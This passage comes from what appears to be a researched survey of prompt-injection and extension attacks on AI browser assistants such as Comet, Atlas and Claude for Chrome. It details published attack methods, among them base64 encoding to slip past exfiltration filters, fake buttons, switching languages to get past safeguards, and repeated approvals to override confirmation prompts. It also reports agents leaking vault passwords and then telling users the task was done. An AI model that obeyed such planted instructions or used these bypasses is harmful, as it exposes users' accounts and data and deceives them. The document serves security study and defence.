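Perplexity lets people start a conversation with its assistant through a link that contains the question. In LayerX's attack, the attacker writes the question and sends the link by email or puts it on a website. The link also contained a setting that affected where the assistant looked for an answer. LayerX found that an unrecognised value for this setting made the assistant look in its memory of the user instead of searching the web. That memory could include emails the assistant had helped to write and meetings it had arranged, and the assistant could also access the user's connected Gmail and calendar accounts.

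Perplexity had a safeguard that checked outgoing data for sensitive information. LayerX got past it by having the assistant first convert the data to base64, a standard way of rewriting data with a limited set of characters. In base64, "Ines" becomes "SW5lcw==". Anyone can easily reverse the conversion, but a filter that looks for names or email addresses will not find them in the encoded text. The assistant then ran a short program that sent this text to LayerX's server.

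If Ines clicked such a link in a message about her tent delivery, a filter that scans web pages for planted instructions would miss them because they are in the link's address. The filter would also have to treat the address as untrusted text, but a question in a link looks the same to the assistant as one Ines typed.

LayerX says that one of its test links copied all the messages in a connected email account and that another collected calendar invitations. It told Perplexity about the attack in late August 2025. By LayerX's account, Perplexity saw no danger to users' security and marked the report "Not Applicable". The Hacker News (2025) reports the classification as "no security impact". Stealing a mailbox would be a security problem, so the two companies presumably disagree about what the link did. LayerX does not explain Perplexity's reasoning further, say how often the links worked,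 or report a fix. CometJacking is therefore less well supported than Brave's attack, which Perplexity accepted and tried to fix.

### Instructions in a calendar invitation

In March 2026, Zenity disclosed an attack on Comet in which its research team used a calendar invitation to take files from a user's computer. Anyone who knows a person's email address can usually send them an invitation, and the description can contain any text, of any length.

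A browser can display the folders on the computer it runs on if the user types a file:// address. Web pages can't open those folders, but Comet's agent could, without a special tool for reading files, because it could navigate wherever the user could.

The first part of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a calendar invitation that began with plausible details of a job interview, followed by many blank lines, so a person would have had to scroll to see the rest. Text below the gap imitated a button. When Comet reads a page, it gives each clickable element an identifier, and the researchers wrote their text in the same form so that the agent would take it for a working control. They had also extracted Comet's hidden instructions, which included reminders in a particular format, and they copied that format to tell the agent that the calendar's real "Yes" button was broken.

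When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed the fake button to the researchers' website, which contained a second set of instructions. The researchers wrote these in Hebrew because they had found that another language made it easier to get past the safeguards. They also presented the next steps as a treasure hunt and avoided words such as "password". A button on the site led to the computer's folders. The agent searched them, opened a file of dummy credentials, and put the contents in a web address that it then visited.

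Zenity calls the attack "zero-click", meaning that the user did nothing beyond making an ordinary request. According to Zenity, the attack took less than a minute. In one run, Comet displayed a warning after it had sent the data, too late to prevent the leak. In another, the agent worked in the background and gave no warning.

The researchers refined the invitation by sending it between two of their own Google accounts and trying it with many different requests. They say an attacker could repeat this until the invitation worked reliably, then send it to the real target only once. That is plausible, given how much the automated search in SOPBench improved some attacks, but Zenity publishes no success rate. The practice runs would produce unusual traffic, which Zenity thinks could help catch the attacker.

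Perplexity reproduced this attack and classified it as critical, so there is no real dispute that it worked. The company then blocked the agent from opening local files, in the browser's code and not through the model's judgement. This took several attempts:

- On 22 October 2025, Zenity reported the flaw.
- On 23 January 2026, Perplexity issued the block. Four days later, Zenity got past it with an alternative form of address that displays a file's source.
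- On 11 February, Perplexity issued a second patch, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes another bypass, found later, in which adding an ending that looked like a document type to the address got it past the filter. The overview does not say whether Perplexity has fixed this. Both bypasses suggest that the block depended on how an address was written and not on what it opened. Persuasive wording cannot override a rule in code, but developers still have to anticipate every route to the files.

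### From an invitation to a password vault

Chrome keeps the passwords stored in its own manager away from the model, as Parker explained, but a separate password manager installed in the browser can give the model a way to reach passwords. In September 2025, Perplexity announced a partnership with 1Password. The 1Password extension fills in passwords on websites and can log the user in to the 1Password site, where their whole vault is visible.

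To log in to 1Password on a new device, a person needs the account password and a Secret Key, which is created on the user's device and which the company cannot recover. An assistant inside the browser needs neither once the user has unlocked the 1Password extension. In the set-up that Zenity tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours and logged the browser in to the vault automatically.

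In the second part of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*, the user again asked Comet to handle a calendar invitation, this time with all the instructions in its description. The agent opened the vault, searched for an entry, revealed its password, and sent the username and password out in a web address. It then returned to the calendar and told the user it had completed the task.

In a more ambitious version, the agent took over the 1Password account. It opened the settings and started a password change. The extension filled in the current password, and the agent entered a new one that the researchers had chosen. 1Password then offered a recovery document containing the Secret Key, and the agent sent the key and the account's email address to the researchers. With those and the new password, an attacker could log in as the user and read everything in the vault, and the user's old password would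 no longer work.

The takeover worked only if the extension was unlocked with automatic sign-in on and the user had not turned on a second login check, such as a code from a phone, which the attacker could not have passed. At a company that manages its employees' logins centrally, the agent would have needed an administrator's approval to change the password. None of these measures would have prevented the first version of the attack, in which the agent copied an entry from a vault that was already open.

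1Password concluded that the attack did not reveal a vulnerability in its product. This is reasonable, since the product's encryption and login worked as designed and the agent was acting through the user's own session. The company still added settings to turn off automatic sign-in and to require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. Zenity says that using both settings would have prevented the attack, but that the defaults had not changed when Zenity published its findings.

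Perplexity improved its detection of planted instructions, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from specific websites. Blocking the 1Password site would have stopped the whole attack, but users had to set this up themselves. Zenity said in a statement that Perplexity "addressed the underlying browser-side agent execution issue" before publication. According to the technical account, however, users are still exposed unless they change the default settings.

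### A page that pretends to be a game

In the attacks so far, the researchers disguised a request as part of an ordinary task. LayerX's BioShocking, published in June 2026, used a game that is won by giving wrong answers. LayerX named the attack after the video game BioShock, whose main character obeys a hypnotic phrase.

The user opens a puzzle page and asks the assistant to play. The page accepts 5 as the answer to the first question, 2 + 2. After the assistant has adjusted to this rule, the next instruction is to open another address on the site and copy the text there. That address redirects to a private GitHub code repository belonging to the user's employer. In the test, the assistant copied a dummy username and password for a remote computer from a plain text file and entered them as the answer to the last question, which sent them to LayerX.

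LayerX reports that the attack worked on all six products it tried: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Anthropic's Claude extension. Its explanation is that an assistant stops applying real-world rules when it treats the situation as a game.

The test does not establish this explanation, because LayerX does not report a control in which the same assistants met the same redirect on a page that accepted 4 as the answer to 2 + 2. Trail of Bits had got Comet to copy a Gmail inbox through a redirect without a game, so the disguised destination may explain much of the result. In LayerX's test, the user had also asked the assistant to win the game, which made copying the text look like part of the task.

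LayerX's claim that an attacker could use the method to execute "any instruction they want" goes far beyond the evidence. LayerX demonstrated only one kind of theft and does not say how many attempts each product needed.

LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, months before it published the attack, and lists these outcomes.

| Maker | Product | Outcome according to LayerX |
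|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | Fixed |
| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | Attempted a fix that did not hold |
| Perplexity | Comet | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou | Fellou | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | No response |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | No response |

The Hacker News (2026) also attributes its account of these outcomes to LayerX and quotes none of the makers. LayerX does not explain how it tested OpenAI's fix or why it thinks Anthropic's fix failed. Because the attack is disguised as a game, a maker could block one puzzle and still be vulnerable to another.

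### What seven browsers let their agents reach

In their audit at the University of Washington, Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined what an agent could reach if an injection succeeded, rather than looking for the most persuasive injection. They tested seven products in January and February 2026, using their own accounts and harmless pages about the tastes of a fictional Alice. One page said that Alice liked cats, and it contained a frame with a second page that said she liked horses. An agent that mentioned horses in its answer must have read the frame.

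Roesner and Kohlbrenner recorded a behaviour as present if they saw it once. When an attempt failed, they repeated it at least three times in new chats. The table shows the results most relevant to leaks between sites. It lists Atlas twice because its Agent Mode, which lets the assistant act on pages, behaved very differently from its ordinary mode.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
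|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | After switching to Agent Mode |
| Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

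Atlas in Agent Mode, Gemini, Claude and Comet could all read a frame from another site and type into the page containing it. The same-origin policy therefore does not stop these agents from moving data between the two sites, and the main protection left is the model's refusal to obey the attacker. This kind of leak requires both abilities. Edge's assistant could read every open tab, but it could not type into a hostile page.

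Firefox was the most restrictive. Its assistant received the text of a page only when the user pressed a button, with no indication that the page contained a frame. As a result, the assistant could do little except summarise.

The researchers then carried out one attack, on Atlas in Agent Mode. They built a page with a frame from another site and a text box that submitted its contents automatically. Atlas summarised the page, included the frame's contents, and typed the summary into the box, which sent it to the researchers' server. The attack also worked with the instructions in the frame and the private data on the surrounding page.

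The second direction is more worrying because many sites show adverts in frames, and an advert beside an inbox would be next to a great deal of private data. In the first direction, a hostile page would rarely have anything valuable to frame, because most sites with private data don't let strangers embed their pages and browsers increasingly withhold cookies from embedded frames.

The researchers used simplified instructions in this attack and did not try to write a convincing injection. In a related test of whether agents would obey a page, they told each agent to take any actions the page specified. Atlas in Agent Mode complied, while Claude, Comet and Gemini refused because the instructions came from web content. Those refusals are mildly reassuring, since the user had given permission, but they don't show whether the agents would resist a better-disguised injection.

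OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is fair if the question is whether an outsider could have stolen from an Atlas user with that exact page, but it does not address the researchers' main point that the browser would not have prevented the transfer if the model had followed the malicious instructions.

Brave, Google and Microsoft responded constructively. The researchers' published accounts differ on some of the other companies. According to the paper, Perplexity had not replied, but according to a later University of Washington article, Perplexity declined the report and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, and Microsoft's Edge did relatively well in the tests. The test pages are public, so other researchers can check that result.

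The audit also found that private data could leak before the user submitted it to any site. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude could read a password typed into a form, even though the screen showed only dots. Claude could also run its own code in any page, because it is an extension with access to every site. In their public FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner name Claude as the product to be most careful with.

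Comet's memory also carried information between sites. When the researchers asked what animals Alice liked, Comet combined answers from pages they had visited earlier on different sites. A hostile page could add a false statement to the same memory without containing any instruction. The researchers suggest that a fake bank page could put a false phone number in memory, which the assistant might give the user weeks later as the bank's own. They did not carry out this attack.

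Zenity later successfully attacked two of the products that had withstood these tests. *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that when a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize their inbox, a hostile email made it send out the contents of their Gmail. The attack worked even in the mode in which Claude is supposed to ask before acting. Zenity also planted false entries in Edge's browsing history, and Copilot read and trusted them and leaked the user's entire private history. Roesner and Kohlbrenner had not tested whether agents could read that history.

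## Demonstrations of unauthorised actions and command execution in released products

How far a hijacked assistant can go beyond leaking data depends largely on what the software around the model connects it to.

### How a sentence becomes an action

*Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) examines two open-source agentic browsers and seven Chrome extensions with built-in agents, which share a design. The user types a request into a task panel, which passes it to a background process. That process queries the language model and turns the reply into clicks, typing and page visits. Small scripts inside each web page send the page's text to the background process over a message channel. Chrome runs each website in a separate process, so a hostile page can't normally reach other sites or the agent's controls.

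The message channel was vulnerable because the background process didn't verify that requests came from the user. The researchers built a page that exploits a memory flaw in the browser, takes over the page's own process and sends a forged request. All nine products were vulnerable. In the researchers' examples, an attacker could retrieve a paper the victim had submitted to a conference website and send phishing emails in the victim's name. The attack needs an exploitable browser flaw, but the researchers counted at least one suitable flaw in Chrome every two months on average from 2023 to 2025.

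An attacker who controls only the agent's clicks can take a single action in an account or make a lasting change to a setting, which are the first two levels of command execution. The third level, reading local files, requires a browser that gives its assistant access to them. The fourth, running a program, requires a local helper program or a connected tool that accepts commands. Stored memory adds no new powers, but an instruction saved there can take effect in a later session.

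### BragJack: one extension, five assistants

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed BragJack, an attack in which one malicious browser extension took over assistants in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that each assistant has a privileged part inside the browser that takes commands from one trusted web page. That page is on gemini.google.com for Gemini in Chrome and on perplexity.ai for Comet. Weizman's extension put code into the trusted page, so its commands appeared to come from the product's maker.

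The user must first install the extension. It needed two common permissions. One lets an extension change web pages, and ad blockers use it too. The other, declarativeNetRequest, lets an extension alter network traffic. The table shows what Forever Security says the extension could then do.

| Product | Control the agent | Read local files | Use camera and microphone | Take other browser data | Maker's response |
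|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | No | Yes | Yes | Profile, screenshots | Fixed January 2026, paid $7,000 |
| Comet | Yes | Yes | No | Profile, history, screenshots | Paid $7,000 |
| Edge | Yes | No | No | None | Fixed July 2026, paid $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Yes | No | No | None | Paid $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | No | No | None | Paid $600 |

Controlling the agent let the attacker act in the user's accounts. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) describes one demonstration in which the extension made an agent summarise the user's emails and send them out. The file access in Chrome and Comet reached the third level, and the camera and microphone access in Chrome also went beyond the browser's sandbox. Forever Security does not list running a program among the results for any of the five.

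According to Malwarebytes' *Chrome flaw let extensions hijack Gemini's camera, mic, and file access* (2026), Chrome ran the Gemini web app in a privileged panel, and an extension that injected code into the panel gained the same privileges. The extension didn't control the agent, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented this.

Weizman first published the Chrome flaw in March 2026, two months after Google had fixed it. Only the Chrome and Edge flaws have entries in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, rated the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10, while the Edge flaw is rated 4.2. The evidence for the flaws in Comet, Opera Neon and Claude is Forever Security's own account. If their makers paid the bounties it lists, they presumably accepted that something was wrong.

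### Forcing a prompt instead of planting one

Weizman uses the term "prompt forcing" for controlling an agent by sending text through the channel the user types into, so that nothing marks the text as untrusted. The attacker can also read the model's replies and answer its objections while posing as the user. In contrast, a model may refuse an indirect prompt injection because it comes from web content, as Claude, Comet and Gemini did with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test page.

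Prompt forcing requires the attacker to have an extension in the victim's browser. By contrast, Notebookcheck reports that Zenity took over five assistants in August 2026 using only ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations. An extension with access to every site could also read the user's mailbox without using an assistant. Prompt forcing matters most when the extension has access only to the assistant's own website, because the assistant can reach accounts that the extension can't.

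### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In April 2026, LayerX reported an attack of this kind, which it called ClaudeBleed. Anthropic's Claude extension accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts that another extension had put there. LayerX's test extension, which declared no special permissions, made Claude send an email, share a Google Drive file with an outsider and copy code from a private GitHub repository. Sending an email is a first-level action, but sharing a file is second-level because the outsider keeps access after the session ends.

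Claude was supposed to ask the user before taking sensitive actions. LayerX bypassed this check by repeatedly sending a message of approval until Claude went ahead. Claude still refused some actions, such as sharing files that belonged to an organisation, so LayerX changed the page to make the "Share" button read "Request feedback", then told Claude to click it.

Anthropic responded in May by adding an approval step and limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) describes a weakness in this fix that another firm, Manifold Security, found in May and made public in July. Three of the tasks are practice prompts, and three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. IT-Branschen adds that the fixed tasks can create meetings and update sales leads, so an attacker could change account data as well as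 read it.

The Claude extension started a task when it detected a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from the user or from a script, but the extension didn't check. Another extension could therefore add the button to the page and click it with a script. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic's patch changed what could be requested, but other extensions could still make the requests.

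In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on. An extension can make Claude read a user's email silently only if it can run code on claude.ai and the user has turned off approvals. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, overstates the risk by writing that any extension a user installs can "quietly hijack" Claude and make it read their email.

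Manifold demonstrated the forged click by pasting six lines of code into the browser's developer console. It did not need to build a malicious extension, because an extension's script could make the same click. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 of the Claude extension and confirmed that the check was missing. The finding is therefore better supported than most demonstrations, which only the firm that made them has vouched for.

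Manifold also found that Claude's side panel started with approvals turned off if its address contained a certain setting. Only the Claude extension could create that address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit it. LayerX had already reported starting a session with approvals turned off in an earlier version.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and then closed both. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the forged click and was still open "pending a complete fix". On the side panel problem, it argued that the setting applied only to tasks the user had already told Claude to run unattended. According to Manifold, Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June, but the code for the forged click had not changed by 7 July. The Hacker News had found no patch or public response by 14 July.

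VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes an even earlier flaw in the Claude extension. Researchers at Koi got a website to send prompts to Claude without a malicious extension or a click from the user. Anthropic patched the flaw.

### A hidden interface in Comet

In November 2025, the browser security firm SquareX reported that an interface in Comet could run programs on the user's computer. The interface uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to tools. Some of these tools are programs on the user's machine that Comet has to start, but an interface that starts any program it receives can also start malware. SquareX told SiliconANGLE (2025) that traditional browsers allow local access only with explicit registry entries and the user's consent.

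SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* describes the attack in four steps:

1. Comet comes with two extensions that it hides from the user's list. One collects analytics, and the other operates the agent.
2. The attacker loads a malicious extension with the same identifier as the analytics extension, and it takes that extension's place.
3. The malicious extension inserts a script into a perplexity.ai page, and the script passes a command to the agent extension.
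4. The agent extension runs the command through the MCP interface.

In the demonstration, this command launched ransomware, so the attack reached the fourth level. But the language model was not involved. SquareX's test shows that Comet's own software could start a program, but it does not show that text on a web page could cause Comet's model to start one.

Perplexity called the claims "entirely false" and said the attack required a person to load the extension by hand in developer mode, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*. In Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity's Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*, Perplexity adds that users must consent to installing a local tool and confirm any further commands from it. SquareX replied that it had not installed a local tool or given any extra consent. Both accounts could be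 accurate if users see consent screens when they add a tool the normal way, but SquareX's script bypassed those screens.

SquareX conceded to SecurityWeek that replacing the extension requires user interaction. This weakens the demonstration considerably, because an attacker who can persuade someone to load an unknown extension in developer mode could probably persuade them to run malware directly. SquareX's broader concern was that an attacker might reach the interface another way, such as through a flaw in Perplexity's website, a phished employee or a compromised supplier. SquareX did not demonstrate such an attack, which would be much more dangerous because one breach could affect many users who had done nothing unusual.

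Perplexity said that it knew of no attacks on Comet users and that SquareX had not responded to its request for access to the bug report. SquareX says that Perplexity silently updated Comet after the demonstration and that outside researchers reproduced the attack. If Perplexity did change the interface in response, the report is unlikely to have been entirely false.

### From a web page to Claude Desktop

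*ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) describes a later attack on Anthropic's software that did require the model to follow the attacker's instructions. Claude Dispatch let users send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Weizman found that an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai could also use Dispatch. A malicious extension that controlled that site could therefore pose as the user and give the desktop agent instructions.

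The test used four handwritten prompts and software that automatically clicked the "Allow" buttons. Claude did not install an unfamiliar package at first, so the attacker sent reassurance written as if it came from the user. Claude then installed the package, which opened the Calculator app, a harmless action that shows the attacker's code ran outside the browser. Weizman reports no success rate, and Claude might have been less likely to install a more obviously harmful package.

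Because Dispatch connects devices, an attack can start on one computer and run code on another. An employee might install the extension at home and use the same Claude account on a work laptop. The attacker could then run code on the laptop even if the employer had blocked all extensions there.

Anthropic received the report in May, accepted it, and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. In a post dated 4 November, Weizman still called the flaw exploitable until then. Weizman also writes that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack, but demonstrates it only on Dispatch.

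### Instructions saved in memory

Some assistants save notes about the user and add them to the model's input in later sessions. If Ines tells her assistant that she prefers two-person tents, it can use that preference the next time she shops. An attacker who adds a note can influence her later sessions without sending her to another hostile page.

LayerX described such an attack on ChatGPT in October 2025 and named it Tainted Memories. It uses cross-site request forgery, an old technique in which one website makes the browser send a request to another. The same-origin policy does not block every such request. The attack worked as follows:

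1. The user is logged in to ChatGPT and clicks a link to a malicious page.
2. The page makes the browser send ChatGPT a request to save the attacker's instructions. The browser includes the user's login cookie, so ChatGPT accepts the request.
3. In a later chat, ChatGPT adds the saved instructions to the model's input along with the user's new question.

An ordinary web request plants the note in the model's memory, so the model doesn't have to follow any instructions on the malicious page. The injection takes effect only when the model reads that memory. LayerX says the note carries over to every browser and device where the account is used. Atlas users were more exposed because Atlas logs them in to ChatGPT by default.

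A saved instruction can resemble a backdoor, since both can stay unnoticed until the right request comes along. But they change different parts of the system. Let $m$ be the saved memory, $u$ the user's request and $o$ the page the assistant is reading. As before, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $j$ is an injected instruction. The assistant chooses its next action from one of these:

$$\underbrace{\pi_{\theta}(m \oplus j,\ u,\ o)}_{\text{instruction in memory}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\pi_{\theta'}(m,\ u,\ o)}_{\text{backdoor in the weights}}$$

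A malicious instruction in an assistant's memory affects one account, and deleting the note that contains it removes it. Otherwise it can survive a change of model, because the new model reads the same notes. A backdoor affects everyone who uses the poisoned model. Replacing the model with a clean one removes the backdoor, but clearing an account's memory does not. Memory is also easier to inspect because it is readable text, whereas no one can read a backdoor directly from the weights.

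The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* summarises *Bad Memory* (July 2026), in which Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues planted instructions in agents' memory files. The instructions could be used to attack both the current session and later ones, but how well they worked depended on the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

LayerX's demonstration of Tainted Memories doesn't prove its claim that the attack can "execute remote code". A user asked ChatGPT for help with a program, and the saved instructions made it add a line that fetched code from the attacker's server. The attacker's code would run only if the user then ran the program. ChatGPT displayed a warning, which LayerX considers easy to miss, and LayerX acknowledges that ChatGPT might block some attempts. The demonstration showed a lasting change to an account (the second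 level), followed by bad advice.

According to a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, normal prompts could trigger "code fetches, privilege escalations, or data exfiltration" in LayerX's tests. LayerX gives no success rates and withheld the technical details to prevent others from copying the attack, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. Its account includes no reply from OpenAI.

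LayerX also says that Atlas users are "up to 90% more vulnerable" to phishing than users of Chrome or Edge. This figure comes from a separate test in which Atlas let through 97 of 103 malicious pages, while Chrome stopped 47% and Edge 53%. The test indicates how easily a user might reach a malicious page, but it did not measure how often the memory attack works.

### What "execution" meant in each case

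The reports use "execution" for several different events, and only two of the demonstrations below ended with the attacker's program running outside the browser.

| Demonstration | What the report says the attacker can execute | What the demonstration showed | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBleed (LayerX) | "arbitrary prompts" | Claude sent emails and shared files | First and second |
| Tainted Memories (LayerX) | "remote code" | ChatGPT wrote unsafe code for the user to run | Second |
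| Comet's MCP interface (SquareX) | "arbitrary local commands" | Ransomware started | Fourth |
| Claude Dispatch (Weizman) | Code on the operating system | Calculator opened | Fourth |

LayerX also mentions a "remote shell" in its ClaudeBleed test. The term normally means a tool that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's operating system, but LayerX built this one into its own extension for convenience and used it to send instructions to Claude. Zenity's takeover of a 1Password account also ran no program, although it could have exposed every password in the victim's vault. The levels describe where an attack takes effect, and an attack confined to the browser can do more damage than one that opens Calculator.

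"Code execution" can also refer to the start of an attack. Lee and colleagues use it for the memory flaw that gives the attacker control of a page's sandboxed process. The attacker's code runs there before the assistant does anything, and the forged request then extends the attack to the user's other accounts.

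## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Researchers built all the attacks described so far. Security companies and academics have searched live websites, emails and code repositories for attacks by other people and found thousands of planted instructions. Most are crude, and many are pranks or attempts to keep AI models away. None of the surveys by Unit 42, Google, Microsoft and academic groups documents a case in which a planted instruction made a user's browser assistant leak data or run a command.

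### What Unit 42 found on real pages

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a detailed catalogue of web pages containing prompt injections in March 2026. It found them through telemetry, the data that the company's security products report back. It does not say how many pages it checked or how many contained an injection, so its percentages can't show how common these pages are.

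The catalogue lists 22 techniques. Ten concern where the attacker puts the text, and twelve concern how the attacker disguises or words it.

| Purpose | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Make text invisible to people | Zero-size text, text positioned off the screen, display settings that suppress it, full transparency, text in the background colour |
| Put text outside the page's ordinary content | An image's markup, an element's attributes, a script that adds the text after the page loads, the end of a web address |
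| Leave text in plain sight | Ordinary text, for example in a footer |
| Disguise the characters | Invisible characters between letters, lookalike letters from other alphabets, a command split across several elements, garbled punctuation, reversed text direction |
| Encode the text | HTML character codes, base64 and similar schemes, web-address encoding, one encoding inside another |
| Persuade the model | Several languages, code-like syntax, social engineering |

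Unit 42 illustrates most of the elaborate techniques with one scam advert for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 injections intended to convince an AI advert reviewer that the advert had already passed its checks. An attacker who doesn't know which text a filter will catch has good reason to try many versions at once. Elsewhere the methods were simpler. About three-quarters of the pages had only one injection, 37.8% of injections were visible on the page, and 85.2% used social engineering, such as a false claim of authority.

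The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). Another 6.2% were aimed at unauthorised transactions, the category most relevant to an assistant with access to a user's accounts. One page was designed to make an agent buy running shoes, and another to make it send $5,000 through PayPal.

Unit 42 rates an attack's severity by the attacker's intent rather than the outcome. It rates an instruction to delete a database as critical, for example, although most browser assistants have no database to delete. It knows of no confirmed successful attack on a working advert reviewer, and it names no victim in its other cases.

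### How common injections are on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari et al. (2026) measured how often injections appear by searching 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages came from only 285 hosts. Searches of two services that scan internet servers raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

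The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one aim.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the model, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override its task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Extract data | 13 |

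Nine of the 13 attempts to extract data asked for the developer's hidden instructions, and only four asked for other secrets.

Even eight pages per million probably overstates the danger to browser assistants. More than half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. An assistant that reads the DOM, the accessibility tree or a screenshot would not encounter them. Many of these injections were meant to influence crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk.

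About 81% of the injections in Common Crawl came from website operators. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in user contributions such as comments, so attacks like the hostile review in Ines's shop were rare in this sample.

To test whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of them to 13 models in four page formats and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs, because that format removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The models had no access to accounts or tools, so these figures don't measure the risk of a data leak.

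In a study published in April 2026, Google also searched Common Crawl for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent behind them, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, advice to AI summarisers, self-promotion and attempts to deter AI agents, including a page meant to lure them to another page that never finished loading. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google saw little use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

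Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be, for example, from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google expects further growth because assistants are becoming more capable, and therefore more valuable targets, and because attackers can automate more of their work.

### Companies that plant memories

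Microsoft (2026) found companies putting "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites that open the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This method resembles two of LayerX's demonstrations combined. CometJacking put instructions in a link, and Tainted Memories saved them for later sessions.

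If Ines clicked such a button on a tent maker's blog, her assistant might recommend that company's tents months later, and she would have no reason to connect the advice with the click.

Microsoft reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different requests, from 31 companies, for AI assistants to save an instruction favouring the company. All 31 were real businesses, and free software creates buttons that carry such requests. Microsoft did not count how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction, and it says success varied between assistants and over time. It calls the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning", although nobody tampered with a model's training. The companies wanted favourable recommendations, not private data, but an attacker could try to save a more harmful instruction the same way.

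### Targeted attacks on GitHub

Attackers were more careful on GitHub, where AI agents that sort bug reports and review code often hold valuable access tokens. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, examined 142.7 million bug reports, proposed code changes and comments. They found 2,281 pieces of hidden text addressed to AI. Two-thirds were messages that projects had left for their own agents, and only 43 were attacks.

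Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal the agent's secrets. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied how the project set it up. One attacker hid a comment in a bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project, telling the agent to encode its access token in base64 and store it under an innocuous name. Like the encoding in CometJacking, this was a way around a filter, here GitHub's automatic masking of secrets.

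Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models with simulated tools. Four models never complied, while the fifth, a small and fast model, followed eight of the attacks. Each model gave only one response per attack, and the researchers don't know whether any of the attacks worked on GitHub itself. They did find a real agent obeying hidden text in a project's template, which harmlessly asked agents to state which tool and model they were using.

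A browser assistant might never receive these attacks, because they were in HTML comments, which GitHub leaves out of the page it displays. Agents that read the raw text do receive the comments. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online.

### Poisoned models and training data

No released browser assistant is publicly known to have carried a backdoor, whether from poisoned web text, doctored traces or a tampered base model. Researchers created all the backdoors described in earlier sections.

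Criminals have published model files that contain malware, which is a different attack from poisoning training data. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can hold code that runs as soon as a developer loads the model. The security company JFrog reported in February 2024 that it had found about 100 malicious models of this general kind on Hugging Face. The code attacks the developer's computer before the model processes any text, and it need not change how the model behaves. Safer file formats prevent this attack by storing only the weights, but they don't prevent backdoors, which are in the weights.

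There is also little evidence that anyone has poisoned training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of the expired-domain attack and found none. But the web contains enough injected text to reach the quantities used in experiments. Khodayari and colleagues found 2,722 pages with the same template for making a model ignore its instructions and return random numbers. That is more than ten times the 250 documents used to train models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

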